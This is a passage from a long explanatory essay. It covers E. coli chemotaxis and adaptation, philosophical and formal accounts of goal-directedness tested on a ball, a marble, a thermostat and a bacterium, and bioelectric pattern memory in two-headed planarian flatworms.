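Barkai and Leibler (1997), in *Robustness in simple biochemical networks*, proposed a mechanism that needs no such tuning. In its simplest form, CheR works at a constant rate and CheB acts only on active receptors. Methylation then stays level only at the activity where CheB removes methyl groups as fast as CheR adds them, and that activity does not depend on the attractant. They tested a more detailed model by randomly changing its reaction rates and protein amounts, which gave 6,157 altered versions. When they changed every quantity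 by a factor of two, over 80 per cent of the versions stayed within about 15 per cent of perfect adaptation, though adaptation time varied widely. Similarly, halving *k* in the one-line rule slows recovery but does not change where it ends.

The next test was in living cells. According to the course chapter *Exact adaptation in the chemotaxis pathway*, Uri Alon and colleagues engineered bacteria whose CheR level they could control, and then gave them a saturating dose of attractant. As CheR went from about 0.4 to 6 times its normal level, adaptation time fell from 22 minutes to one minute, and the normal rate of tumbling more than tripled. The precision of adaptation stayed close to perfect, with no clear trend. (These times are in minutes because a saturating dose requires far more methylation than the small changes a cell meets as it swims.)

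CheA also speeds up CheB by passing it phosphate, but bacteria whose CheB cannot accept the phosphate still adapt exactly. The feedback they need comes from CheB acting on active receptors, as Barkai and Leibler had assumed.

*Robust perfect adaptation in bacterial chemotaxis through integral feedback control* (Yi, Huang and colleagues, 2000) showed that the Barkai–Leibler model contains integral feedback, and argued that any system that adapts perfectly despite such variation must have it in some form. If that is right, anyone who observes robust perfect adaptation can infer this part of the mechanism's organisation before knowing the molecules.

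Adaptation is not always exact. Neumann and colleagues tested several attractants and found that adaptation became less precise as the concentration rose, most likely because the receptors were running out of free methylation sites. In the worked example, this would put an upper limit on *m*. If *m* could not go above 0.2, a jump in *c* to 0.3 would leave activity stuck at 0.4. *Phenotypic diversity and temporal variability in a bacterial signaling network* reports that single cells recovered to 79 per cent of their earlier activity on average, with large differences between cells.

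This imprecision seems to do little harm to climbing. In simulations by Neumann and colleagues, lowering the precision to about 60 per cent hardly slowed the cells' climb, though they gathered less tightly around the peak. Imprecision might even help the cells. Adaptation to serine and cysteine fails at roughly the concentrations where these amino acids begin to slow the bacterium's growth, and Neumann and colleagues speculate that evolution favoured this failure because it keeps cells away from harmful amounts.

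### How much the cell finds out

In *E. coli chemotaxis is information-limited*, Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2021) asked how much information about the gradient a cell acquires as it climbs. They held cells in place in a chamber and repeatedly switched the attractant from 100 micromolar to 110 or 90, recording CheA's activity in 442 cells. They also measured the random fluctuations in this activity at a constant concentration. They tracked free-swimming cells to learn what changes in concentration a bacterium normally encounters and how fast it climbs.

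In shallow gradients the cells acquired only about a hundredth of a bit of information per second. Determining whether a cell is heading up or down the gradient takes one bit if both are equally likely. A run lasts about a second, so the cell has far less information than that to guide when it tumbles, and its bias towards moving uphill is slight. According to the study, where the concentration rises by about a fifth per millimetre, the cell drifts uphill at roughly 4 per cent of its swimming speed. That is still 66 per cent of the fastest climb possible with so little information.

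Berg and Purcell showed in 1977 that the random arrival of molecules limits how accurately any cell can sense a concentration, and many biophysicists assumed that bacteria came close to this limit. In *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules*, Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2024) found that in shallow gradients *E. coli* gets about a hundred times less information than the limit allows, because of noise in its own signalling. Endres notes that a cell at the limit would still climb only a few times faster, and would like to see the result checked with detailed simulations of the biochemistry.

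The bacterium's record of the past is noisy and only slightly changes the odds of a tumble, but over many runs this is enough to move it up the gradient, even though it doesn't know which direction that is.

### What the words pick out

"Remembers" refers to the methylation level and the two enzymes that keep it up to date, CheR and CheB. Cells that lack both enzymes tumble roughly as often as normal cells and still respond when attractant arrives. But they climb gradients very poorly, because they have no record of the concentration a few seconds earlier. Removing only CheR lowers methylation so much that the cell hardly ever tumbles.

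"Compares" refers to what happens at the receptor and its CheA, where attractant and methylation push activity in opposite directions. A cell without the aspartate receptor can't make this comparison for aspartate but can still make it for serine, which binds to a different receptor, while a cell without CheA can't make it for either. Barkai and Leibler, who are physicists, use the same word for a later step, writing that the system's activity is "continuously compared" with a reference value.

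"Seeks" refers to a loop rather than to any single molecule. The loop runs from the receptors through CheY to the motors, and then through the water, since each run changes the concentration that the receptors detect next. Deleting CheY breaks the loop. The cell still has its receptors and both methylation enzymes, so its methyl groups presumably still track the concentration. But the cell cannot tumble, so that record no longer affects where it goes.

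These deletions show that mental words for cells can be tested, despite the complaint that they are too vague. Each word implies a prediction about what the cell will stop doing when a particular part is missing, and the predictions were correct.

### What a sceptic can still deny

A sceptic can accept every measurement and still say that *adaptation* is a better word than *memory*. The course chapter compares the bacterium's adjustment to human eyes getting used to a dim room, and few people would say that their eyes remember the sunlight. The methylation level is also a very poor record. In the worked example, one second at a concentration of 0.3 leaves the same *m* as a long stay at 0.12, so the cell cannot respond differently to the two histories. But the eye's adjustment mainly keeps vision in working range, whereas the bacterium uses the difference between the record and the present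 concentration to time its next tumble. That is closer to what people do with a memory, though the sceptic could still call it adaptation.

The comparison doesn't require anything like a judgement either. A pair of kitchen scales also lets two influences oppose each other and moves according to the difference. Whether the cell compares is a separate question from whether it is conscious. Mark Solms, who studies the brain basis of consciousness, said on the podcast that he doubted consciousness was involved insofar as there is "an algorithm that just runs its course", although he thought several competing needs might change this.

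Chemists can now describe all this without mental words, as a sceptic might point out. But Macnab and Koshland listed "memory" among the keywords of their paper years before anyone knew that methyl groups held the record. The word described something for biochemists to look for, though "stored signal" might have done just as well, as "voltage" might have in Levin's work on tissue growth.

"Seeks" is the most open to dispute, because the feedback rule's set point is a level of receptor activity, not a level of food. A cell that has adapted to almost no food is as close to that set point as a cell surrounded by food. The cell climbs because methylation lags behind changes in concentration. If methylation kept up perfectly, receptor activity would never change and the cell would not climb at all. In many of the experiments, the cells also climbed towards an attractant they cannot digest, which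 raises the question of whether a bacterium can be mistaken.

Anyone defending the word "seeks" has to look instead at where the cells go. When Neumann and colleagues released simulated cells at one side of a patch of attractant, the cells drifted to the peak concentration and stayed near it, although nothing in them specifies the peak as a target.

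## What makes a mechanism goal-directed

A marble in a bowl and *E. coli* in a patch of attractant both end up in one place, although nothing in either of them specifies that place as a target. Anyone who thinks the bacterium has a goal and the marble has none should be able to say what the difference is. Philosophers, engineers and biologists have proposed several answers, which one can test on four cases: a ball rolling down a hillside, the marble in its bowl, a thermostat that runs a heater to keep a room at 20 degrees, and *E. coli* climbing a gradient.

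### Negative feedback

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow wanted to make purpose a respectable scientific idea again. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), they separated *active* behaviour, which the object powers itself, from *passive* behaviour, such as the flight of a thrown object, and they thought that only active behaviour could have a purpose. The ball and the marble presumably don't qualify, since gravity moves them. The clearest cases of purpose involve *negative feedback*, in which an object's remaining distance from its goal controls what it does next, as in a target-seeking torpedo. A clock doesn't work this way, even though somebody built it for a purpose, because its hands are not heading for any final position.

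If a machine that chases a moving light turns too far each time it corrects itself, its swings can grow until it misses. Rosenblueth and colleagues noticed that people with a damaged cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain, make very similar swings when they lift a glass of water to their mouths. They suggested that the cerebellum's main function is to control this kind of feedback.

The thermostat easily passes the test. The bacterium also passes, but nothing in it measures its distance from the peak concentration of attractant. If a goal is whatever the error signal refers to, the bacterium's goal is a level of receptor activity.

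Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, attacked the 1943 paper's definitions of behaviour and goals. The paper defined behaviour as any change of a thing in relation to its surroundings, so a still object "behaves" whenever other things move around it. It defined a goal as a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation" with another object or event. Taken loosely, that would include a ball coming to rest against a wall. Rosenblueth and Wiener, in *Purposeful and Non-purposeful Behavior*, answered that Taylor seemed to object to nearly everything they had written.

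Better wording might deal with those complaints, but a soaring bird is a harder case. The 1943 paper lists soaring as passive behaviour because the bird uses energy from the air, so a vulture gliding towards a carcass would have no purpose. Dropping the energy requirement would fix this, but the marble would then count as goal-directed again, since the slope of the bowl pushes it towards the bottom more strongly the further out it is. Feedback also needs a signal from the goal. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, mentions a salmon that swims home to a stream that has dried up. The fish still seems to have a goal, although no signal can come from the stream.

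### Persistence, plasticity and independence

The theoretical biologist Gerd Sommerhoff and the philosopher Ernest Nagel looked for a more general pattern that would include feedback as one example. Its two main parts were plasticity and persistence, which Levin and Resnik also use. In the more exact definitions of Tugby (2024), *The property of goal-directedness*, a plastic system may also reach the outcome by different routes, and a persistent one compensates for disturbances within some range and so stays on course. Nagel's example was the human body, which keeps the water content of the blood at about 90 per cent.

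The marble seems to have both properties. It reaches the bottom from any side, and if someone flicks it, it returns. Nagel therefore adopted a further condition from Sommerhoff, *orthogonality*. It requires the disturbance and the compensation to be independent variables, meaning that any value of one could occur with any value of the other at a given moment.

For a marble of mass *m* at a small distance *x* from the bottom of a round bowl of radius *R*, the force pulling it back is approximately

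F = −mgx/R

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. Once *x* has a value, *F* has one too. A marble two centimetres from the bottom of this bowl cannot have zero force on it, or a force pushing it outwards. The supposed compensation is just a consequence of the marble's position.

By contrast, a room can be cold while the heater is off. This happens briefly whenever someone opens a window in winter, until the thermostat turns the heater on. The bacterium also passes, because its methylation lags behind the concentration of attractant.

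Whether the condition excludes the marble depends on what one is allowed to vary. Someone could change the force at two centimetres by swapping the bowl for a flatter one, just as someone could cut the thermostat's wire. To exclude the marble but not the thermostat, Nagel needs a reason to hold the bowl fixed but not the wire. The delay might provide one, since the heater lags behind the temperature but the force on the marble never lags behind its position. However, a thermostat that responded instantly would then have no goal, which is odd because it would be a better thermostat.

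### Goals that nothing reaches

Plasticity and persistence describe systems that succeed, but plenty of behaviour aims at something that never happens. The philosopher Israel Scheffler imagined a cat crouching at a mousehole from which no mouse emerges. We can't identify the cat's goal just by saying that it would have chased a mouse if one had appeared, because it would also have gone after a bowl of cream, and we don't want to say that it was crouching there for cream.

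Tugby shows that the "would have" reply has a problem even without the cream. Suppose the owner would offer the cat salmon the moment a mouse appeared, and the cat would then forget the mouse. In that case the cat would not have caught the mouse, though catching it was the cat's goal. One can add "unless something gets in the way", but a list of everything that might get in the way would never end. If "something" just means whatever stops the cat from catching the mouse, the definition reduces to the tautology that the cat would catch the mouse unless it didn't.

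Philosophers met the same difficulty when they tried to define *fragile* as "would break if struck". Many concluded that fragility is a real property that explains what would happen, rather than a summary of it. Tugby suggests treating goal-directedness the same way. This may be right, but it does not help determine whether a bacterium is goal-directed.

Okasha thinks the best hope for a real category of goal-directed things lies in their inner states, not their observable behaviour. A goal-directed thing would have an inner state, not necessarily conscious, that represents the end state and helps to cause the behaviour. If this is the test, a thermostat might do better than *E. coli*, because the thermostat's dial setting corresponds to the temperature it maintains, while no part of the bacterium corresponds to the peak of the gradient. Tugby doubts that such simple systems literally represent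 anything.

### Selection history

Another way to handle failure is to look at where the behaviour came from. In the 1970s the philosopher Larry Wright proposed that a thing does something for the sake of an end if doing it tends to bring about that end, and if the thing does it because of that tendency. Ruth Millikan later developed a related theory, in which an item's purpose is based on what its ancestors did that explains why they left copies. Most sperm never reach an egg, but each one still has that purpose, because sperm persisted through earlier generations by reaching eggs. Looking at history also accounts for the salmon.

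On this account, a ball has no goal because no earlier balls left descendants by rolling downhill. A thermostat has a goal only because people designed thermostats and kept making them. Even then, as Tugby notes, a designer's intentions may not settle what a machine's goal is, since a guided weapon could turn out to home in on innocent people. *E. coli* has a goal because its ancestors benefited from swimming towards food. When it swims towards an attractant that it cannot digest, it has presumably missed that goal.

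Selection explains what a behaviour is *for*, which may differ from what the organism is aiming at. Wright's example was freshwater plankton that move up and down in the water each day. Experiments with artificial lamps show that they are keeping the light around them roughly constant, but Wright said the function of the movement was to keep their oxygen supply steady. Okasha thinks the benefit is more likely to be avoiding predators, but he accepts that function and goal can differ. A stag's antlers have a function, but it makes no sense to ask what their goal is.

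A second difficulty concerns things with no history. If an accident assembled an exact copy of an *E. coli* cell from loose molecules, the copy would climb gradients as well as any other *E. coli*, and its proteins would do the same jobs. Millikan accepts that such a copy has no purposes of this kind. Anyone who thinks goals depend on how a system works now will find this hard to believe.

### Self-maintenance

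Matteo Mossio and Leonardo Bich trace a system's goals to what it does for itself. An organism's activity helps to maintain the organisation that makes the activity possible, so the organism has a stake in how well that activity goes. A cell that finds no food eventually breaks down. A thermostat's goal belongs to its owner, because the thermostat does not fall apart when it lets the room freeze and does not replace its parts when they wear out.

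*A Matter of Time* (López-Díaz and Gershenson, 2026) uses Mossio and Bich's work to compare a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell. All four can show stable or recurrent behaviour, but the standards that govern their persistence have different sources. A candle flame is a difficult case because it keeps itself going by melting and vaporising the wax that feeds it. Defenders of the account can reply that a cell builds many different parts that depend on one another, such as enzymes and a membrane, whereas a flame has almost no parts to maintain. They then need to specify how many parts a system must have to count as goal-directed.

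Tying goals to the maintenance of a body also seems to leave out many human goals. A smoker reaching for a cigarette has a goal, and so does a hunger striker, though neither is maintaining a body. In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama extend the idea from bodies to patterns of behaviour. Habits and goals can support or disrupt one another, and an action is a mistake when it disrupts their coordination. This helps explain the smoker's goal, but the implications for a bacterium, which has so few habits, are less clear.

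### A surrounding field

The biologist Daniel McShea and the philosopher Gunnar Babcock think that a larger structure, a *field*, surrounds a goal-directed thing and guides it from outside. A bacterium that strays can get back on course because the gradient guiding it extends to where it has strayed. In Thoughtforms Life Podcast's *Discussion with Daniel McShea and Gunnar Babcock 1*, McShea applied the idea to people. He takes their motives to be large-scale patterns of brain activity that govern the smaller-scale activity within those patterns, so the field is outside the neurons but inside the person.

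This account explains persistence without needing a target stored in the cell, which suits *E. coli* well. But the Earth's gravity surrounds the ball and the marble in the same way, so they seem to count as goal-directed too. The thermostat is harder to classify, because the air around it has a temperature but the 20-degree target is set on the dial. The mutant bacteria that lack CheA are also a problem for the account. They sit in the same gradient as normal cells but do not climb it, so at least part of what directs a normal cell must be inside it.

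### The intentional stance

Daniel Dennett's intentional stance focuses on the person predicting a system rather than on the system itself. The predictor works out what the system ought to believe and want in its situation, then predicts that it will do whatever makes sense given both. If this works better than the alternatives, the system has beliefs and desires in the only sense that Dennett thought mattered. He considered a lectern that "wants" to stay where it is. The prediction that it will stay there is correct, but anyone could have made it without the stance, so the stance adds nothing. The same is true of the ball and the marble. The stance helps very little in predicting a thermostat, but saying that a bacterium "is looking for aspartate" lets us predict its behavior without working through a lot of chemistry.

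The stance can mislead researchers. Okasha describes the hunting spider *Portia*, which appears to study the terrain, then plan a detour to its prey, even when the route takes the prey out of sight. In experiments, researchers found that it follows a simple rule about horizontal lines in its field of view. Someone who credited it with a plan would have predicted many detours correctly but misunderstood how the spider makes them.

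A critic might also say that we need the stance only because of our ignorance, and that a good enough chemist could do without it. Dennett replied that a being who predicted people molecule by molecule would still miss a real pattern in their behaviour. If he is right, the stance is less subjective than its name suggests.

### The verdicts

Not all of these writers discussed all four cases, so some of the verdicts below are inferences from their tests.

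| Account | Ball on a hill | Marble in a bowl | Thermostat | *E. coli* | The bacterium's goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative feedback | No | No | Yes | Yes | A level of receptor activity |
| Persistence and plasticity, with independence | No | No | Yes | Yes | The peak of the gradient |
| Selection history | No | No | Only through its makers | Yes | Food |
| Self-maintenance | No | No | No | Yes | Staying alive |
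| Surrounding field | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Yes | The peak of the gradient |
| Intentional stance | No | No | Barely | Yes | Whichever goal predicts best |

*E. coli* passes every test, and the ball has goals only under the field account. This answers the worry that if a cell's chemistry does not rule out goals, stones must have them too. Several criteria separate cells from stones, and their defenders had reasons for them besides wanting that result. But the last column shows that the accounts disagree about what counts as success. A cell that reaches the peak of an attractant it cannot digest has succeeded according to two of the accounts and failed according to another.

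Psychologists who study animals often use "goal-directed" more strictly. Okasha cites Anthony Dickinson's two criteria, under which an action must depend on the animal currently wanting the outcome and on the action causing that outcome. If a rat has learned to press a lever for food and keeps pressing after experimenters have put it off that food, it is acting out of habit. *E. coli* would probably fail, since it keeps moving towards attractants that do it no good. Okasha finds the second criterion too demanding even for animals.

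### Does a bowling ball have a goal?

Levin Lab goes further than any of these accounts, except perhaps the field account, by granting the bowling ball a minimal goal. One reason is practical, as the roller coaster illustrates. For Levin, a goal exists wherever goal-based tools such as cybernetics help an engineer predict and control something. The other reason is that a ball obeys a *least-action law*, a rule in physics that uses a single quantity to pick out its actual path from all the possible ones.

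These reasons give different answers about what has a goal. Least-action laws cover planets and light rays as well as balls, so if obeying one is enough, practically everything has a goal. The practical test is more selective, and it isn't obvious that the ball passes. Cybernetics deals with sensors, set points and errors, and a ball has none of them. An engineer can rely on a ball to roll downhill, but a builder can rely just as much on a brick to stay put. A slow ball will also stop in a shallow dip halfway down the hill, even though there is lower ground just beyond the rim.

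Levin's claim does imply that everything has goals, at least if one accepts the argument from physics. The word "goal" can still be useful. Everything has a temperature, but "temperature" is informative because we can measure that some things are hotter than others. Levin proposes a similar scale, the *cognitive light cone*, which is the outer limit in space and time of the largest goal a system can work towards. But using it requires knowing which goals the system has, which is what people disagree about.

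The concession may also give the critic too much. Someone who says that a cell is just following physics could agree that it has a goal in the sense that a bowling ball does, because they only doubt that it has anything more. Levin would do better to point out that *E. coli* burns fuel to swim up a gradient of attractant molecules, whereas the molecules diffuse down it.

### One thermostat, several goals

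Dennett never gave the intentional stance a mathematical form. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, do this for a simplified version. They describe a system by its *policy*, π, which gives the probability of each action after any history of actions and sensor readings. They then imagine an environment, ε, that takes in those actions and sends back sensor readings. It also produces a success signal from time to time, which the system cannot detect. The policy is *optimal* for that environment if, for every other policy π′,

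P(success at least once | π, ε) ≥ P(success at least once | π′, ε)

When this holds, one can consistently describe the system as believing that it is in ε and trying to succeed there. Its real surroundings may be quite different from ε, since beliefs can be false.

McGregor and colleagues prove that every system has at least one goal-directed interpretation, though it may be trivial. If a system's behaviour is deterministic, there is an environment for which its policy is the *only* optimal one. In this environment, success becomes permanently impossible as soon as the system does anything other than what it actually does. A ball rolling down a hill could thus be interpreted as believing that any other motion would make success impossible.

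Several readings can fit one system because behaviour reveals only a combination of beliefs and goals, and a change in one can make up for a change in the other. Take a thermostat that switches the heater on below 20 degrees and off above it. All of these descriptions fit:

- It wants the room to be at 20 degrees and believes that the heater warms it.
- It wants the room to be as far from 20 degrees as possible and believes that the heater cools it.
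- It doesn't care about the temperature, but believes that one wrong switch will cost it everything.

Insisting that the beliefs be true would remove the second reading, but it would also prevent us from ever describing a system as mistaken.

Even knowing how a system learns does not let an observer separate its beliefs from its goal. McGregor and colleagues give the example of an agent whose first move succeeds with probability 0.9, but which cannot tell whether it succeeded. The agent then needs action A to succeed a second time if the first move worked, or action B to succeed for the first time if it failed. Only one success counts, so the agent should choose B, even though the first move probably worked. An observer could describe the agent as believing that it had failed, when it merely has no reason to plan for the case in which it has already succeeded.

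*E. coli*'s tumbles are partly random, which adds a complication. Ordinarily, a random policy is never the single best one, because it is a mixture of deterministic policies and can be optimal only if they all do equally well. But it can be the single best when memory is limited. For example, a driver who must take the second of two identical exits, but can't remember whether he has passed the first, will fail if he always exits or never exits. If he tosses a coin at each exit, he will succeed a quarter of the time. Perhaps some of the bacterium's randomness makes sense for a similar reason, given how little it can remember.

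McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their mathematics cannot yet rank different descriptions of systems as pursuing goals, although Dennett thought the intentional stance was much more useful for some systems than for others. Their result rules out the definition that a system has a goal if it can be consistently described as pursuing one, but it does not show that all such descriptions are equally good.

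### Whether goals are in the observer

Some writers conclude that goals depend on the observer. *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior* (Samengo, 2017) starts from the fact that goal-directed behaviour takes many starting states to a few end states. This lowers the system's *entropy*, roughly the number of arrangements it might be in. But the basic laws of physics never erase information about the past, so the information about the starting state must have moved outside the system.

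Samengo argues that whether a system has a goal depends on where the observer draws its boundary, and illustrates this with Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that guards a small door between two chambers of gas and lets molecules through in only one direction. All the gas ends up on one side, as if shrinking were its goal. If the observer includes the demon in the system, the apparent goal vanishes, because the demon's memory holds a record of where each molecule came from and so the total entropy has not fallen.

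Whether a mechanism has a goal depends on where one draws its boundary, so the boundary should be stated. This dependence is a weak reason to think that goals are imaginary, since a car's speed is real even though it depends on what one measures it against. Some boundaries are also less arbitrary than others. A bacterium makes and repairs its own membrane, whereas we separate Maxwell's demon from the gas only because we are interested in the gas.

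*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion from attempts to measure goals in AI systems. One such measure is how well the assumption that a system is pursuing a goal predicts its behaviour. The paper uses the example of a mouse in a maze with cheese. If a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it turns, the mouse will reach the black hole even by wandering at random, so its behaviour cannot show whether it was trying to. Even with real cheese, it is unclear whether the mouse wants this piece, any piece, or just to stop being hungry. The paper concludes that such a measure shows only how well a formal model fits a system.

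But how well a model fits is partly a fact about the system. Once someone has specified the cheese model, a hungry mouse will fit it better than a sleeping one, whoever does the measuring. Which goal the model should name is a more serious problem, which experiments can reduce but not remove. In Wright's plankton example, light in a lake rises and falls together with oxygen and the risk from predators, so models based on any of the three predict the same movements. When a lamp is used to vary the light separately, the plankton follow the light.

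Okasha questions instead whether "goal-directed" names a single kind of thing. Biologists have applied the term to salmon finding their streams, salamanders regrowing limbs and tadpoles turning into frogs, but knowing how one of these works reveals little about the others. People also tend to see purposes where there are none, so perhaps the examples belong together only because they remind us of someone trying to do something. Even then, each could have a real mechanism for reaching its end state.

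### Looking inside

If a system's behaviour fits several goals, looking inside it may help us choose between them. Albantakis (2017), in *A Tale of Two Animats*, discusses simulated creatures, or *animats*, that she and her colleagues had evolved in a simple computer world. Each animat had to catch falling blocks of size 1 and avoid those of size 3. Its brain had at most two sensors, two motors and four elements in between. The team evolved 50 populations for 60,000 generations each, and 13 of the populations produced animats with perfect scores.

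Of the 13 animats, six had evolved brains with loops, in which elements influence one another in both directions. In others, signals ran only forwards from sensors to motors. Anyone watching either type would say it was trying to catch small blocks. Albantakis argues that a forward-only brain is a cascade of switches with no natural boundary, so it isn't a separate entity that could have goals of its own. In a harder version of the task that required more memory, the animats evolved more integrated brains.

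The experiment shows that systems with very different internal structures can perform equally well, but not that the loops matter for having goals. That claim relies on *integrated information theory*, a disputed theory of consciousness that measures how far the parts of a system constrain one another. Albantakis claims only that the animats with loops meet one requirement for having goals. *E. coli* does better on this requirement than a simple thermostat because its receptors and methylation enzymes affect each other inside the cell, while the thermostat's loop runs through the air in the room.

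López-Díaz and Gershenson also look inside the system, but they focus on how it makes itself. They start with a diagram of an organism that makes and assembles its own parts, then remove relations from the diagram to see which capacities remain. This leads them to distinguish conditions that other writers treat as one. A system is *autonomous* if it regenerates the structures that control its own processes, and *goal-directed* if its activity favours its continued viability. They reserve *agency* for systems that also adjust how they interact with the environment in anticipation of what may happen. They object to theories that count any system with a preferred state as an agent, because an observer can find such a state in almost any system.

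Their theory is new and mostly untested. But a biochemist can measure whether a cell rebuilds its enzymes, and the result doesn't depend on how anyone describes the cell. This makes regeneration a better guide than behaviour to whether a goal belongs to the system or to its owner. It is still a poor guide to what the goal is, because a cell that rebuilds all its proteins might be after aspartate, food or a steady level of receptor activity. Finding out which would take an experiment on the bacterium like the one that used a lamp on the plankton.

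## Whether growing tissues pursue a target shape

A salamander that loses a limb regrows the missing part and then stops, whether the cut was at the wrist or the shoulder. Levin (2023), in *Bioelectric networks*, treats this as goal-directed behaviour by a group of cells. A single cell can keep its own acidity steady, but in Levin's account the cells of a limb work together towards a *target morphology*, the anatomy at which growth and rearrangement stop.

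The claim that a growing tissue pursues a target shape requires evidence that something in the tissue stores the target, and separate evidence that the cells respond to the difference between the target and the current body. Growth that stops at the right point doesn't show either. When biologists silence certain genes in planarian flatworms, regrowing worms go on adding nerve tissue long after normal worms have finished, so these genes normally help stop growth. The stopping mechanism might depend on a record of the whole body, or only on how crowded the nearby cells are.

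### How voltage could store a shape

Levin thinks that patterns of voltage store the target. Every cell pumps ions across its membrane and lets them leak back through channels, which usually leaves the inside negative. *Gap junctions*, small pores that join the insides of neighbouring cells, let ions pass from one cell to the next. A standard equation for the voltage *Vᵢ* of one cell in such a network is

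C dVᵢ/dt = −I(Vᵢ) + Σⱼ gᵢⱼ(Vⱼ − Vᵢ)

Here *C* is the membrane's capacity to hold charge, and *I* is the current through the cell's own channels and pumps. The sum covers the cell's neighbours *j*, and *gᵢⱼ* measures how easily current flows through the junction with each one. The sum moves the cell's voltage towards its neighbours' voltages, so a well-connected patch of cells tends to settle at a single voltage.

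Many channels open or close depending on the voltage, so a cell's own currents can balance at more than one voltage. Neighbouring patches of cells could therefore stay at different voltages long after the cause of the difference had gone. Gap junctions can be voltage-sensitive too, and *Gap Junctional Blockade Stochastically Induces Different Species-Specific Head Anatomies* (Emmons-Bell, Durant and colleagues, 2015) compares them to transistors for this reason. A junction that closed when the voltages on its two sides differed too much would keep the boundary between patches sharp. New cells would take on the voltage of their neighbours, so the pattern could outlast the cells that first formed it.

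Such a pattern would be much less detailed than a blueprint. *The Multiscale Wisdom of the Body* describes it as storing "rough anatomical setpoints" and gives the example of the "electric face", a pattern of voltages in the embryo that helps determine which genes become active in each part of the future face. Altering the pattern changes the face in predictable ways. This is good evidence that voltage is a signal in development, but a signal can switch on the genes for an eye without recording what a face should look like.

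### Two-headed flatworms

The best evidence for storage comes from planarians, which can regrow a whole body from a fragment. Durant, Morokuma and colleagues (*Long-Term, Stochastic Editing of Regenerative Anatomy via Targeting Endogenous Bioelectric Gradients*, 2017) cut the heads and tails off genetically identical *Dugesia japonica* worms. They kept the trunks for two or three days in octanol, an alcohol that blocks gap junctions, and then moved them to spring water. Octanol washes out of the tissue within a day. Three weeks after the cut, about 25 per cent of 593 fragments had a head at each end and 72 per cent looked normal. The rest had no eyes and no clear shape.

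The researchers then cut both heads off 100 of the two-headed worms, this time in plain water. All 100 grew two heads again, and worms kept doing so for months, until they were too small to cut.

Octanol had also affected worms that looked normal. When the researchers cut 155 of these in plain water, up to eight weeks after the treatment, 23 per cent grew two heads. A second dose made little difference, as 24.5 per cent of the 439 worms that received it grew two heads. Even adjacent pieces of the same worm could turn out differently.

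Before the second cut, these worms matched untreated ones in anatomy, the position of dividing cells and the activity of several genes that mark heads and tails. But a voltage-sensitive dye showed that their tails were *depolarised* like a head, meaning that the cells were less negative inside than in an ordinary tail. The dye shows only the outer layers of the worm, and the comparison covered only worms that later grew two heads.

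Durant and colleagues next tried to reverse the change with SCH-28080, a drug that blocks an ion pump and makes planarian cells more negative inside. They cut and treated 102 two-headed worms, and 34 per cent grew back with one head and stayed one-headed through at least four more rounds of cutting. All 102 control worms remained two-headed. The drug also reduced the rate at which normal-looking worms became two-headed to 1 per cent.

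A mutation is very unlikely to explain these results. Octanol is not known to cause mutations in the worms, and a mutation would hardly disappear in a third of them after treatment with a pump blocker. Durant and colleagues acknowledge that lasting changes in how cells package their DNA may play a part alongside voltage.

### A stored target or a switch

The obvious alternative explanation is a developmental circuit with more than one stable state. At each wound, the genes that build a head and the genes that build a tail suppress each other until one set dominates, and voltage only influences which. *The Role of Early Bioelectric Signals in the Regeneration of Planarian Anterior/Posterior Polarity* (2019), from Levin's own laboratory, describes something close to this. Depolarising the tissue in the first three hours after a cut was enough to produce two heads, apparently by triggering a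 system of mutual repression. A two-headed worm would then stay two-headed because conditions at each new wound are the same as at the last, without anything in the worm having to represent a whole body.

The persistence of the change doesn't favor either account, since engineers also build computer memory from circuits with two stable states. Durant and colleagues call their mechanism a "bistable pattern memory switch". The two accounts give the same explanation, in different words, of how the worm stores the drug's effect. They differ on whether anything compares the body with what the worm has stored.

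The evidence here leans towards the switch. If the normal-looking worms had a target of two heads, their one-headed bodies did not match it, yet they lived that way for weeks and changed only after someone cut them. Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025), in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, reply that the pattern represents what to build if the animal is injured. That is possible, but it makes the pattern more like a standing instruction than a set point, since a thermostat compares the temperature with its set point all the time, not only after a disturbance.

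The 25 per cent figure is also hard to reconcile with the idea of a new target, because a record of two heads should produce two heads every time. Durant and colleagues suggest that in an untreated worm a signal travels from head to tail and maintains the tail's identity. Octanol interrupts the signal, and the depolarised tail then prevents the signal from recovering, so head and tail pathways compete at random after each cut. In this model, the normal-looking worms have lost their old target without gaining a new one.

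Headless worms might provide a better test. *Formation and Spontaneous Long-Term Repatterning of Headless Planarian Flatworms* reports that blocking the ERK signalling pathway for three days after a cut can leave a worm without a head. Between 4 and 18 weeks later, such worms repattern themselves without a new injury. This looks more like correction than anything in the octanol experiments, though a weakly stable headless state might also break down by itself. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could use octanol to make worms two-headed, then cut them and block ERK so that they grew no heads. If the body corrects towards a stored target, those worms should eventually grow two heads, and worms without the octanol treatment should grow one. If the headless state merely breaks down, the earlier treatment should make no difference.

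It would also help to know how many shapes the tissue can store. Emmons-Bell and colleagues used octanol on another flatworm, *Girardia dorotocephala*, and produced heads like those of several other species. That is more than two outcomes, but they arose at random. If someone could specify an unfamiliar shape as a voltage pattern and grow it from several different starting anatomies, it would be much harder to describe the circuit as a switch with a few settings.

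Planarians have brains and nerve cords, so they are an imperfect example of memory without neurons. Pietak, Bischof and colleagues (2019), a team that included Levin, built a computer model of how fragments form heads and tails. When they tested its predictions, they found that the nervous system helps direct which end becomes the head and which the tail.

Other laboratories have confirmed parts of this account. Biologists knew of two-headed planarians a century ago, and other groups have produced them by silencing the gene for the protein β-catenin. In the 1940s and 1950s, Marsh and Beams used electric fields to reset the head-to-tail direction of flatworm fragments. *Physiological controls of large-scale patterning in planarian regeneration* reports that the drug ivermectin, which opens chloride channels, also gives *D. japonica* two heads when the water contains enough chloride to depolarise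 the cells. But drugs that act on serotonin or dopamine signalling can also produce two heads, so it's not clear that voltage is always the cause.

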